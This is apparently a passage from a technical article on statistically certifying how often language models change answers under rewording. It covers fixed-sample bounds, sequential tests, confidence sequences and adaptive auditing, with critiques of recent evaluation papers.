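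The limits are quantiles of the beta distribution, as Brown and his co-authors point out, so most statistical software can compute them directly. In a spreadsheet, the one-sided 95% upper limit is BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k), or BETA.INV(0.95, 3, 48) in this example.

Each inconsistency raises the limit sharply. After 50 consistent comparisons, an inconsistency on the 51st would raise it from 5.8% to 9.0%, and the tester would need dozens more consistent comparisons to bring it back down. Nazeri and colleagues list these jumps among the interval's shortcomings.

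### How many variants a bound needs

A tester who wants to certify a particular rate p can turn the clean-sample equation around. The sample must be large enough that, at rate p, the probability of no inconsistencies is at most α:

(1 − p)^n ≤ α, so n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

Both logarithms are negative, so the ratio is positive. At 95% confidence, a bound of 1% needs ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, which rounds up to 299 variants. A bound of 0.1% needs 2,995. Hoeffding's bound needs far more:

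| Rate to certify | Clopper-Pearson, no inconsistencies | Hoeffding, no inconsistencies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,497,867 |

The Clopper-Pearson column grows roughly as 1/p. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the probability of a clean sample is about e^(−pn), where pn is the expected number of inconsistencies at rate p. This probability falls to 5% when pn reaches about 3. A clean sample is therefore convincing evidence against a rate of p only if a model with that rate would be expected to produce at least about three inconsistencies. If p is ten times smaller, this takes ten times as many variants. Hoeffding's column grows as 1/p² because its margin shrinks only with the square root of n.

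Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra variants than lowering the certified rate, because n depends on the logarithm of α. Certifying a rate of 1% takes 299 variants at 95% confidence, 459 at 99% and 688 at 99.9%.

These are minimum sample sizes, and they certify the limit only if the sample contains no inconsistencies. A model with a true inconsistency rate of 0.5% satisfies a 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of answering 299 variants without an inconsistency. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. The tester can instead plan for 473 variants and allow one inconsistency, which also certifies the 1% limit with 95% confidence. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass that test 92% of the time. The tester has to choose between the two plans before sampling, because switching to the second after failing the first raises the error probability above 5%.

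### Certificates for many questions

Chaudhary and colleagues issued a separate certificate for each of 250 prompt sets about gender, for nine models with two or three types of prefix each. Each certificate has 95% confidence, so up to 12 or 13 of every 250 could be false on average. The 95% still applies to a single certificate if the user chose the question without looking at the results. Confidence that all 250 are true is much lower. If the errors were independent and each certificate had the full 5% chance of being false, at least one would almost certainly be false.

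The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to split the allowed error among the certificates. Each of the 250 gets α = 5%/250 = 0.02%. The chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, so it is at most 5%, even if the errors are related. For 50 clean comparisons the limit on each question becomes:

1 − 0.0002^(1/50) = 15.7%

This limit is much higher than 5.8%, mainly because the sample is small and fixed. Each question would need 143 clean comparisons instead of 50 to bring its limit back to 5.8%, so certifying all 250 together takes slightly less than three times the sampling. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026), a benchmark of reworded mathematical theorems, proposes the same kind of split for testing whether a model's answers depend on wording. With 103 theorems, it sets the threshold for each at α/103.

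The tester does not need the correction to claim only that at least 95% of these limits are correct on average. The correction is necessary for the claim that every question on this list has a rate below 5.8%, and for any claim about questions that someone chose because their results looked good.

### Why averaged bounds don't cover a population

A study with hundreds of certificates can summarize them by averaging. Chaudhary and colleagues do this in their main results, averaging the lower limits and the upper limits separately across prompt sets. The two averages are a fair summary of the certificates, but together they aren't a 95% interval for any quantity.

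Averaging the one-sided limits for the individual questions usually gives a bound that is much too loose for the average inconsistency rate over a fixed list. Suppose 250 questions each have 50 comparisons, all consistent. The average of the limits is 5.8%, and it would still be 5.8% with 10,000 questions. A single Clopper-Pearson limit on all 12,500 comparisons puts the average rate at no more than 0.024%. Because no comparison was inconsistent, this limit is valid even if the rates differ between questions. If some comparisons were inconsistent, Hoeffding's bound would still allow for unequal rates, with a margin of 1.1 percentage points.

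The average of the limits can be much too low as a bound for the population the questions came from. Suppose a model always changes its answer on 5% of all questions and never on the rest, so the population rate is 5%. A tester draws 10 questions at random and tests 1,000 variants of each. There is a 60% chance that the model is consistent on all 10, in which case every limit is 0.3%, and so is the average. Each certificate is correct for its own question, but the limits account for chance only in the draw of variants, not in the draw of questions.

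### Several variants of each question

Pooling the comparisons has the same problem, because comparisons about the same question share its inconsistency rate r(q). If one variant flips the answer, the question's other variants are more likely to flip it too.

The strength of this link is the intraclass correlation ρ, which is the variance of r(q) across questions divided by R(1 − R), where R is the population rate. It is 0 if every question has the same rate, and 1 if each question's answer either always or never changes. With m variants per question, the variance of the observed average is larger than it would be for independent draws by a factor known as the design effect:

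D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Each comparison shares its question with m − 1 others, and each of those adds ρ to the factor D. Dividing the total number of comparisons by D gives the effective sample size, the number of independent comparisons that would estimate the rate equally precisely.

In the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons, 20 on each of 50 questions, if ρ is 0.2, D is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 and the effective sample size is 208. If ρ is 1, D is 20 and the effective sample size is 50, the number of questions. Adding variants helps less and less, because each question can count for at most 1/ρ independent comparisons. At ρ = 0.2 that limit is five, so the 50 questions can count for at most 250 independent comparisons, however many variants are used.

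Thomas and Thomas have some evidence on how strongly failures cluster. They asked nine models whether theorems were true, giving each theorem in its original wording and several paraphrases. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a theorem didn't vary. In the other 21%, the standard deviation of its scores (1 for right, 0 for wrong) was around 0.42, close to the maximum of 0.5. With seven wordings, a single wrong answer already produces a standard deviation of 0.35, so this split is less striking than it looks.

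Their permutation test is better evidence. For each model, they shuffled the right and wrong answers across all the theorems, which removes clustering but preserves accuracy. The share of theorems that a model got right in every wording was about 9 percentage points higher in the real data than in the shuffled data, and the difference was significant for six of the eight models. At these accuracies, a simple model of clustering gives a gap of that size when ρ is very roughly 0.1 to 0.2. They counted wrong answers, not changes from the original answer, so ρ for an anchor rate could differ.

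The design effect is a formula about variances, and putting an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula gives an approximation, without the exact guarantee. It also needs a value for ρ, which a tester can't estimate from a sample with no inconsistencies. Two exact alternatives avoid ρ altogether by treating each question as one observation:

- If all 20 variants of all 50 questions are consistent, the tester can count each question as a single clean result. With 95% confidence, the chance that a new question would show any inconsistency in 20 variants is at most 5.8%, and the population rate can't be higher than that chance.
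- If there are some inconsistencies, the tester can compute the share of inconsistent variants for each question. These 50 shares are independent and lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's bound applies to them. The limit is their average plus 17.3 percentage points.

Both methods require the tester to draw the questions at random from the population. With either method, the extra variants add little to a population certificate, because testing one variant of each of the 50 questions and finding no inconsistencies would have given the same 5.8% limit. If the tester had compared one variant for each of 1,000 different questions and found no inconsistencies, the limit would be 0.3%. This would take at most about twice as many calls to the target model, because each question needs its own answer to the anchor prompt.

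## Sequential tests and bounds valid at any stopping time

A tester who fixes the sample size in advance has to test every variant in the sample, even when the result is obvious early. If 10 of the first 20 answers are inconsistent, there is little point in drawing another 279. Most testers would rather watch the results arrive and stop when they have seen enough, but bounds for a fixed sample size may not hold when the results determine the stopping point.

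### What repeated checking does to the confidence level

Suppose a tester wants to certify that an inconsistency rate is below 10%. They recompute the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit after every variant and stop as soon as it is 10% or lower. This happens at variant 29 with no inconsistencies, 46 with one, 61 with two and 76 with three. Each of these would be a valid test if its number of variants and allowed inconsistencies were fixed in advance, but this tester certifies the rate if any of them passes.

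If the true rate is exactly 10%, every such certificate is false. The chance that the tester has issued one is 4.7% by variant 29, 7.2% by variant 46 and 10.3% by variant 76, about twice the stated error, and it keeps growing with further sampling. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who continuously checks a p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. Continuously checking the Clopper-Pearson limit is equivalent, so a tester who keeps sampling for long enough always gets the certificate.

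The bias certificates now called LLMCert-B originally used a rule of this kind. The first version of that work, *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024), drew between 50 and 200 random prefixes for each set of prompts, stopping once the whole two-sided 95% interval for the probability of a biased response lay below 9% (unbiased) or above 11% (biased). If neither had happened after 200 draws, the result was inconclusive. For GPT-4 with one type of jailbreak prefix, 44% of the certificates about gender were inconclusive.

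The earlier version of the paper describes no correction for repeated checking, but its cut-offs are one percentage point away from the 10% threshold of interest, and this margin protects the verdicts. Recomputing the interval after every draw would wrongly certify a model with a true rate of 10% as unbiased about 4% of the time. The intervals reported with the verdicts are less well protected. At a true rate of 9%, the upper limit would fall below the true rate about 7% of the time, instead of the intended maximum of 2.5%. The later version avoids the problem by always using 50 draws.

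### Wald's test step by step

Abraham Wald published a test in 1945 that is designed for stopping early, the sequential probability ratio test. The tester first names two inconsistency rates, one acceptable and one unacceptable, and the error probabilities they will tolerate. Take 2% as acceptable, 10% as unacceptable, and 5% for each error (passing a model at 10% and failing one at 2%). The test then runs as follows:

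1. After each comparison, divide the probability of its outcome at the 2% rate by its probability at the 10% rate. A consistent pair gives 0.98/0.90 = 1.089, and an inconsistent pair gives 0.02/0.10 = 0.2.
2. Multiply this ratio into a running product, which measures how much likelier all the results so far are at 2% than at 10%.
3. Pass the model if the product reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, and fail it if the product falls to 1/19. Otherwise draw another variant.

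Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Each consistent pair adds 0.085, each inconsistent pair subtracts 1.609, and the boundaries are at 2.944 and −2.944. A model that never changes its answer therefore passes after 2.944/0.085 = 34.6 variants, which rounds up to 35. Each inconsistency costs 1.609/0.085, or about 19 more consistent variants. The whole test fits in a small table:

| Inconsistencies so far | Fail if all fall within the first | Pass at variant |
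|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 35 |
| 1 | – | 55 |
| 2 | 5 | 75 |
| 3 | 25 | 95 |
| 4 | 45 | 115 |

The boundaries control the errors because every sequence of results that ends in a pass is at least 19 times likelier at 2% than at 10%. Summed over all such sequences, the probability of passing at 10% is at most 1/19 of the probability of passing at 2%, so it can't exceed 1/19, or 5.3%. Wald's boundaries therefore hold the error to 5% only approximately. A tester who wants a strict 5% can set the upper boundary at 20, which raises the minimum number of variants needed to pass from 35 to 36.

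A fixed plan with the same two error limits needs 89 variants and allows four inconsistencies. Wald's approximation for the average length of the sequential test gives about 52 variants if the true rate is 2% and 31 if it is 10%. The true averages are somewhat higher because the formula ignores how far the sum jumps past a boundary. If the true rate is near 5%, the sum has no tendency to move in either direction, so the test can run for a long time. The tester can set a maximum number of variants and report the result as inconclusive if the test reaches it, which doesn't increase the chance of a false pass.

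Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, applies Wald's test to AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The test is meant to detect whether an agent has got worse after a change to its prompt, tools or underlying model. In a worked example, a good agent succeeds in 90% of trials and a degraded one in 80%. The test may fail the good agent at most 5% of the time and pass the degraded one at most 10% of the time. Bhardwaj gives 109 trials for a fixed sample and averages of 52 and 34 for the sequential test, which would be reductions of 52% and 69%.

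These numbers don't follow from the paper's formulas, which give 190 trials for the fixed sample and about 54 for the sequential test at either success rate. The 190 is also not a fair baseline, because its formula is two-sided and uses the doubled variance of a comparison between two versions of an agent, while the sequential test compares one version with a threshold. A one-sided fixed test against a threshold needs about 102 trials, so the sequential test saves a little under half of the trials in this example.

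Bhardwaj also reports that the sequential test cut trials by 78% in experiments. An agent that never fails would pass after 20 trials, 80% fewer than a fixed sample of 100, so a 78% reduction is plausible for agents that almost always succeed. The reduction would be much smaller for an agent whose success rate is close to the required 90%.

### Evidence as a bet

Wald's running product is an e-process, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. By definition, if the hypothesis is true, the expected value of an e-process is at most 1, whatever rule the tester uses to decide when to stop. Similarly, a gambler who starts with 1 unit and plays only games that are fair or favour the house can't expect to leave with more than 1, however they decide when to leave.

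Jean Ville proved in 1939 how rarely such a gambler can get rich. If E_t is an e-process for a hypothesis and the hypothesis is true, Ville's inequality states:

Pr[E_t ≥ 1/α for some t] ≤ α

Suppose the gambler leaves as soon as they have at least 20 units. Their expected capital on leaving is at most 1, so the probability that they ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20. A tester can therefore check the capital after every variant and reject the hypothesis if it reaches 20. The chance of rejecting a true hypothesis this way is at most 5%, however long sampling goes on.

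To certify that an inconsistency rate is below u, the tester bets against the hypothesis that it is u or higher. Let X_i be 1 if comparison i is inconsistent and 0 if it is consistent. The capital after t comparisons is:

E_t(u) = Π (i from 1 to t) [1 + λ_i (u − X_i)]

The stake λ_i can be anything from 0 to 1/(1 − u). A consistent pair multiplies the capital by 1 + λ_i u, and an inconsistent pair multiplies it by 1 − λ_i (1 − u). If the true inconsistency rate is p, the expected multiplier is 1 + λ_i (u − p), which is at most 1 whenever p is at least u. The tester can change the stake based on earlier results, as long as they set it before seeing the next result.

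With u = 10%, a stake of 0.89 reproduces Wald's multipliers of 1.089 and 0.2. The highest possible stake, 1.11, multiplies the capital by 1.111 for each consistent pair but loses all of it at the first inconsistency. The tester can also split the capital between the two and leave each half to grow separately. Here is how many variants each strategy needs to certify a rate below 10%:

| Stake | No inconsistency | One | Two |
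|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 29 | never | never |
| 0.89 | 36 | 56 | 75 |
| Half of the capital on each | 31 | 64 | 84 |

The best stake depends on the true rate, which the tester doesn't know. The tester can estimate the rate from the results so far and set the next stake accordingly. In simulated audits by Zhou and colleagues, such strategies generally detected failures more often than strategies with a fixed stake.

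### Confidence sequences and the clean-sample bound

A tester can run this bet for every possible value of u at once, using the same data. The values whose capital has never reached 20 form an interval, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. The true rate is excluded only if its capital ever reaches 20, which happens with probability at most 5%. The intervals therefore form a confidence sequence, meaning that with probability at least 95% they all contain the true rate, however long sampling runs. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build confidence sequences for benchmark accuracy this way, so that an evaluator can stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough.

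The simplest confidence sequence uses the highest stake for every u. After t consistent comparisons, the capital against u is 1/(1 − u)^t. Let η be the allowed error (the α of the earlier formulas). The tester rejects u if the capital is at least 1/η, which happens when 1 − u is at most η^(1/t). The consistency rate, 1 minus the inconsistency rate, is therefore at least:

L_t = η^(1/t)

With η = 5% and t = 50, the consistency rate is at least 94.2%. This is equivalent to the 5.8% limit from the train certificate. Repeated checking generally weakens the bound, but here a tester who checks after every variant gets the same bound as one who fixed the sample at 50.

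Let c be the true consistency rate. The bound at variant t is wrong only if all t comparisons so far were consistent and η^(1/t) is above c, which means c^t is below η. Because c^t falls as t grows, there is a first variant, t*, at which the bound could be wrong. The bound can be wrong at a later variant only if all comparisons up to that variant were consistent, including the first t*. The probability of ever making a false claim is therefore the probability that the first t* comparisons are all consistent. This probability is c^(t*), which is below η. With the 10% rate from the start of this section, t* is 29 and the error probability is 4.7%, however long the tester continues.

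At the first inconsistency, every bet loses all its capital. The lower bound on consistency calculated from the current capital then falls to zero and stays there, even if the next 10,000 comparisons are consistent. By contrast, a fixed-sample upper limit on the inconsistency rate would be 9.0% after 51 comparisons with one inconsistency. Someone who expects an occasional inconsistency should bet part of the capital at lower stakes from the start. Wang and colleagues use the clean-sample bound in their audit of verifiers trained on debate transcripts, where a single damaged answer ends the certificate.

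Strictly, an inconsistency doesn't invalidate bounds the tester has already stated, because the 95% confidence applies to all of them together. If the first 50 comparisons are consistent and the 51st isn't, the tester can still claim a consistency rate of at least 94.2% with 95% confidence. But if 30 of the next 50 comparisons are inconsistent, that claim is almost certainly false, as up to 5% of such claims can be. A tester who keeps sampling should report the later results too.

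### What recent designs save

Researchers have used these tools to find a model's most common answer and to estimate its accuracy. In both cases, the claimed savings depend heavily on the method used for comparison.

Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, certify that a particular answer is the model's most common reply to one prompt, asked again and again. The answer can still be wrong, and the certificate doesn't cover other wordings of the question. The difficulty is that nobody knows all the possible answers in advance, so a more common answer might exist that simply hasn't appeared yet. CITE stops when two conditions hold:

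- A bet that the chosen answer is more common than the current runner-up has multiplied its capital by 60.
- A lower bound on the chosen answer's probability is higher than an upper bound on the probability of any answer not yet seen.

The 60 comes from dividing the 5% error equally among the bet and the two bounds. The bound on unseen answers is loose at first. After 12 replies, an answer that hasn't appeared could still have a probability of 35%. The tester must name the answer before sampling, because the proof doesn't cover picking the most common answer in a sample and then certifying it from the same sample. A tester who doesn't know which answer to name could find it with a separate pilot sample.

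Ota and colleagues tested CITE with Qwen3-30B on a benchmark of emergency-room decisions. It certified at least 98% of cases after about 12 replies on average, while a fixed-sample test with a Bonferroni correction never certified more than 11%, even with 256 or more replies. The baseline's failure is odd because in their own simulation of a similarly concentrated set of answers, the Bonferroni test certified 93% of cases with 64 replies and CITE certified 89%. The gap on the benchmark is therefore probably due more to how the baseline was set up than to early stopping.

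A more informative comparison is with a fixed-sample test by Kim and Ramdas, which doesn't permit early stopping. That test often detected the most common answer more reliably than CITE. On the language model benchmarks, CITE's certification rate was at most 8.7 percentage points lower, a modest loss given that CITE can stop at any time.

CITE improved most clearly on an earlier sequential method, the Martingale Majority Certificate, which Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025) introduced in *Certified Self-Consistency*. That method requires the leading answer to beat both the runner-up and all the other answers combined. When replies are spread over many answers, the leading answer may never beat the rest combined. On a set of science olympiad problems, for which one model gave around 250 different answers per question, CITE certified about twice as many cases as the earlier method with 1,024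 replies per question.

*CELEUS* (2026) estimates a model's accuracy on a large pool of questions and stops when a 95% interval is 5 percentage points wide. It uses a smaller model to predict which answers are wrong, samples more often the questions where that prediction is most likely to be off, and corrects for the uneven sampling. According to the abstract, it evaluates 54% to 62% fewer samples. The comparison is with a simpler sequential method that samples uniformly and doesn't use the smaller model.

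Against a fixed sample the picture is different. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of the same width and confidence from 2,952 randomly chosen questions:

| Benchmark | Simpler sequential method | CELEUS | Fixed sample (Hoeffding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 6,889 | 3,156 | 2,952 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 8,144 | 3,242 | 2,952 |
| AG News (topics) | 15,336 | 5,840 | 2,952 |

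A tester who only wants an interval of that width, and is willing to plan for it, would therefore do better with the fixed sample. CELEUS is useful for someone who wants to watch the interval and might stop for other reasons. It saves labels rather than model calls, because it runs the target model on the whole pool (up to 127,600 questions) before choosing which questions to label. For a consistency certificate, that would help if people had to judge whether each pair of answers agrees. It would be wasteful if a program could compare the answers, because model calls would then be the main cost.

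Cer-Eval, an earlier adaptive method, lacks a valid guarantee because it groups questions using the same results that later go into its interval. In a *CELEUS* simulation built to expose this weakness, Cer-Eval's 95% interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time when the method stopped, compared with 2.1% for the CELEUS interval.

### When the auditor picks the next variant

So far, the tester has decided only when to stop, while the generator supplied the variants. In practice, a tester who sees the model answer inconsistently on prompts with typing errors will want to try more of them. The guarantees that still hold depend on whether the tester chooses variants by a random rule with known probabilities.

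An auditor who samples suspicious variants more often can still bound the inconsistency rate under the original distribution. Suppose the generator has written 1,000 variants, and a uniform draw would pick each with probability 0.1%. If the auditor raises the probability of a suspicious variant to 0.5%, an inconsistency there scores 0.2 instead of 1. If they lower the probability of a less suspicious variant to 0.05%, an inconsistency there scores 2. The expected score of each draw then equals the pool's average inconsistency rate, so betting on the scores still gives a valid confidence sequence. The probabilities can depend on all earlier answers, provided that the auditor records them and none is zero.

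The stakes must be small enough that even the largest possible score can't make the capital negative. Very uneven sampling probabilities allow very large scores, which require small stakes and so slow the growth of evidence. Hsu and Shekhar identify this as one of two reasons adaptive selection can be inefficient. The other is poor prediction of which questions the model will get wrong. In their experiments, uniform sampling sometimes beat the adaptive rules.

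Without known probabilities of selecting each prompt, the results no longer support a bound on the average rate. An auditor who picks prompts by intuition might find inconsistencies in half of them, but this would not show how often the generator's variants cause one. Zhou and colleagues study what such an audit can establish. In their framework, the auditor picks a group of inputs at each step, by any method, and draws one input at random from it. Each group must make up at least a set share of the population, such as 5%.

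To apply this to consistency, the auditor could test the hypothesis that no group with at least a 5% share of the variants has an inconsistency rate above 10%. If the hypothesis is true, no bet on finding inconsistencies is favourable, whichever such group the auditor picks. The auditor might compare a 30% rate with the 10% limit, which multiplies the capital by 3 after each inconsistency and by 0.78 after each consistent pair. Three inconsistencies in a row raise the capital from 1 to 27, enough to conclude with 95% confidence that a bad group exists. This conclusion requires random draws within the group, because three hand-picked prompts that flip the answer don't establish the group's inconsistency rate.

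A successful search for failures is therefore easy to interpret, and Zhou and colleagues found that it can be quick. In one experiment, they simulated a model that was unusually bad at advanced chemistry questions, and an auditor who knew where the weakness was could demonstrate it after 15 to 25 observations. They also audited a language model system that extracts information about patients' circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With the threshold set at 83%, an adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weaker categories without being told which they were.

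An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence than a successful one. To pass a model, the auditor has to reject the claim that their strategy would have found a failing group within a set budget of observations and stayed on it. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reject this claim before the budget runs out with more power than its error rate, because the auditor might still find a failing group on the last try. Even after the budget runs out, rejecting the claim means only that at least one of the groups the auditor picked from then on met the threshold. Passing implies that the model has no failing group only if the auditor's strategy is certain to find one eventually when one exists, and then only as the budget grows without limit. In the simulations, auditors who followed fixed plans often passed models that had a failing group.

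## Separating the effect of wording from random sampling

The earlier examples used a model that always gives the same answer to the same wording. At a temperature above 0, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If the target model gets the train question right nine times out of ten, a tester who compares its answers to the anchor prompt and to a paraphrase will find some inconsistencies even when the paraphrase makes no difference. The raw inconsistency rate therefore includes both the effect of wording and the effect of random sampling.

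### How much disagreement comes from wording

Suppose the model answers "yes" to a yes/no question with probability p on one wording and q on another. If it replies once to each, independently, the replies disagree with probability:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Two replies to the same wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) on one wording and 2q(1 − q) on the other. The average self-disagreement is therefore:

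p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

Subtracting the average self-disagreement from the disagreement between wordings leaves:

p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)²

For example, if the model answers "yes" 90% of the time on one wording and 60% on another, replies to the two wordings disagree 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42% of the time. Two replies to the same wording disagree 18% of the time for the first and 48% for the second, an average of 33%. The difference in wording adds only the remaining 9 points, which is the square of the 0.3 gap between the "yes" rates.

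The disagreement rate between two wordings exceeds their average self-disagreement rate by only the square of the difference between their probabilities of "yes", so small wording effects barely change it. If the two probabilities are 90% and 80%, the replies disagree 26% of the time, compared with an average self-disagreement of 25%. To measure the effect of one rewording, a tester should compare the shares of "yes" directly, where the gap is ten percentage points.

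The result extends to questions with more than two possible answers, where the excess is half the sum of the squared differences between answer probabilities, ½ Σ (p_a − q_a)². It also extends to a distribution of variants, where the pairwise rate, the probability that the answers to two random variants disagree, exceeds the average self-disagreement by twice the variance of the "yes" probability across variants.

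Running the model at temperature 0 removes most of the randomness, but it also hides how probable each answer was. If the answer is a single token, the model always gives the most likely one. Two wordings with "yes" probabilities of 55% and 45% would always disagree, while two with 95% and 55% would always agree. Faghih and colleagues used deterministic decoding, so the conflicts they found come almost entirely from wording. In some of them, the model may have been nearly undecided and a tiny shift in probability may have changed the answer.

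### What a raw certificate covers

A low raw disagreement rate also limits how much wording can affect the answers. If p and q are the probabilities of "yes" under two wordings, the difference p − q equals p(1 − q) − q(1 − p). Its size can't exceed the sum of those two terms, which is the disagreement rate. If a tester certifies an anchor rate of at most 5.8% on a yes/no question, rewording changes the probability of "yes" by at most 5.8 percentage points on average, however much of the disagreement is due to chance.

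This holds only if the tester collects a fresh reply to the anchor prompt for every comparison, as in the train certificate. Running the anchor prompt once and reusing the reply saves calls, but the certificate then applies only to that reply, which may be unusual by chance.

Random sampling matters more when the disagreement rate is too high to certify. If a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, however the question is worded, two independent replies will still disagree 18% of the time. The model would then fail a requirement of at most 10% disagreement. Failing it is reasonable for a user who will rely on a single reply, because the answer is unreliable whatever the cause. A developer who wants to fix the problem needs to know the cause, because training on paraphrases won't help a model whose answers already don't depend on wording.

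A tester can bound the wording effect on its own by asking everything twice. Score "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. For each variant, collect two fresh replies to the anchor prompt (a1 and a2) and two to the variant (v1 and v2), and compute:

(a1 − v1)(a2 − v2)

For a given variant, each bracket averages p − q and the brackets are independent, so their product averages (p − q)². The product lies between −1 and 1, which doubles the margin in Hoeffding's bound compared with a quantity between 0 and 1. With 1,000 variants and 4,000 replies, the margin is 7.7 percentage points. This is a weak guarantee, because an excess of 7.7 points corresponds to a typical gap of 28 points between p and q. Certifying the raw rate is therefore better when possible.

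### Testing whether a rewording changes the replies

Researchers have also treated the problem as a hypothesis test, in which the hypothesis is that the rewording has no effect on the distribution of replies. Rauba, Wei and Van Der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, proposed a test that works for replies of any kind, including free text:

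1. Draw k independent replies to the original prompt and k to the changed prompt.
2. Score the similarity of every pair of replies to the original prompt. These scores show how much the replies vary by chance.
3. Score the similarity of every pair made up of one reply to the original and one to the changed prompt.
4. Measure how far apart the two sets of scores are.

To judge whether the distance is large, the tester pools all 2k replies, splits them at random into two halves, and recalculates the distance, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of splits that give a distance at least as large as the original. If the change has no effect, every split is equally likely, so a p-value of 5% or less occurs at most 5% of the time. The test requires independent replies, but it does not assume a particular distribution or require access to the model's internals.

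The test can miss real changes because its baseline includes only how much replies to the original prompt disagree with each other. Suppose the replies are "yes" or "no", and the similarity score is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the model is split evenly on the original prompt, two replies to that prompt disagree half the time. A reply to that prompt and a reply to any other also disagree half the time, even if the model always says "yes" to the other. The two sets of scores look the same, so the test has almost no chance of detecting the change. The problem is probably smaller for longer replies with graded similarity scores, which carry more information. Adding the similarities among replies to the changed prompt would fix the problem.

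Rauba and colleagues ran the test on changes that should affect a model's replies and on changes that shouldn't. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a meaningful change looks more significant than an irrelevant one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.65 for Mistral 7B, 0.56 for Phi-3 mini and 0.43 for the MagicPrompt model. With the threshold set to flag 5% of irrelevant changes, the test detected 23% of meaningful changes for Mistral, the highest figure among eight models, and 4% for GPT-3.5.

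Rauba and colleagues take these low figures to mean that the models respond to irrelevant changes almost as strongly as to meaningful ones. The figures could also mean the test has little power at the sample sizes used. The AUC alone can't distinguish these explanations. The models tested are also small or old.

A test of equality has a more basic problem as a measure of consistency, because almost every rewording shifts the probabilities slightly. The hypothesis of no effect is therefore almost always false, and a large enough sample will reject it. If the "yes" probabilities are 90% and 88%, about 3,800 replies to each wording give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. With 50 replies to each, a test would miss a gap between 90% and 80% about 70% of the time. The result depends on the number of replies as well as the size of the effect, so the effect size that Rauba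 and colleagues report alongside the p-value is more useful than the p-value.

### Allowing for harmless rewording

Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, also object that an ordinary test can find a significant difference between two queries that mean the same thing, which isn't what the user wanted to know. They therefore change the hypothesis. The user supplies a set of queries they consider equivalent, and the test takes the variation among those queries into account.

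Suppose a model answers "yes" to a collection of equivalent queries with probabilities between 80% and 92%. A new query with a probability of 88% would look like another harmless rewording, even though most queries in the collection have a different probability. A new query with a probability of 50% would look unusual because it is far outside that range.

The tester has to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of replies, so measuring one wording more precisely leaves fewer replies for trying others. Acharyya and colleagues focus their analysis on yes/no replies. They prove that, as the sample grows, the test's false alarm rate is controlled (asymptotic validity) and its chance of detecting a real difference approaches 100% (statistical consistency). Clopper-Pearson gives a guarantee for a fixed number of replies, but these results do not.

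The test is useful for checking whether a model responds to two questions in meaningfully different ways, but it can't replace a consistency certificate. It uses the model's sensitivity to harmless rewording as the baseline for judging other differences. If the probability of "yes" ranges from 10% to 90% over the equivalent queries, the test will flag hardly any new query as different, so inconsistency is hardest to detect in the least consistent models.

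### A noise band made of paraphrases

Experimenters can also compare the effect of rewording with a measured noise level, but the result depends on what they count as noise. In *SCHEDBench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) asked 13 models to solve scheduling problems, such as assigning nurses to shifts, and scored each schedule by the number of rules it broke per assignment. They wrote 470 of the problems in a plain version and in versions that changed only the order of the constraints, the theme (such as a factory or a film studio) or the phrasing.

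For 150 of the problems, each kind of changed version was written three times with different random seeds. The noise level was how much a model's score on a problem differed between seeds. A change counted as a real effect only if the median difference from the plain version was clearly larger than the median difference between seeds.

By this standard, paraphrasing had a real effect on one of the 13 models, Llama 4 Maverick. Its median difference was 0.068 broken rules per assignment, against a noise level of 0.055. Reordering the constraints had a real effect on five models, and changing the theme had a real effect on none.

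Switching from the plain version to a paraphrase changed the score about as much as switching between two paraphrases, but this doesn't show that paraphrases are harmless. The models ran at temperature 0 and answered each version once, so the noise contains little sampling randomness. The seeds controlled which phrasing the program picked, so for paraphrases the noise level is itself an effect of wording. Sharma and Sharma acknowledge that results within the noise don't show the absence of an effect. Measuring how often a model disagrees with itself would have required sending the same prompt several times at the temperature of interest.

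The medians also do not show changes that affect only a minority of problems. GPT-5.5 had a median difference of zero for each of the three changes. But when Sharma and Sharma made all three changes at once, the share of the 470 problems for which the model produced a valid schedule fell from 84.0% to 61.5%. On one type of project scheduling problem, that share fell from 82% to 20%. An inconsistency rate would count these failures even when the typical problem is unaffected.

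### Calculating the probabilities for one prompt

A tester with access to the model's token probabilities can measure the randomness in its answers to a single prompt without sampling, by searching the tree of possible replies. Each step of the search takes one forward pass, which is a run of the model on a partial reply.

Nazeri and colleagues search this tree for harmful replies to get a lower limit on their total probability, which can be tiny. For one prompt asking for the ingredients of an explosive, the search found harmful replies with a total probability of about 4 in 10 million at temperature 1. Sampling with the same number of tokens found none and gave an upper limit of 5.2%. The true probability could be anywhere between those figures, so a lower limit alone can't show that a model is reliable.

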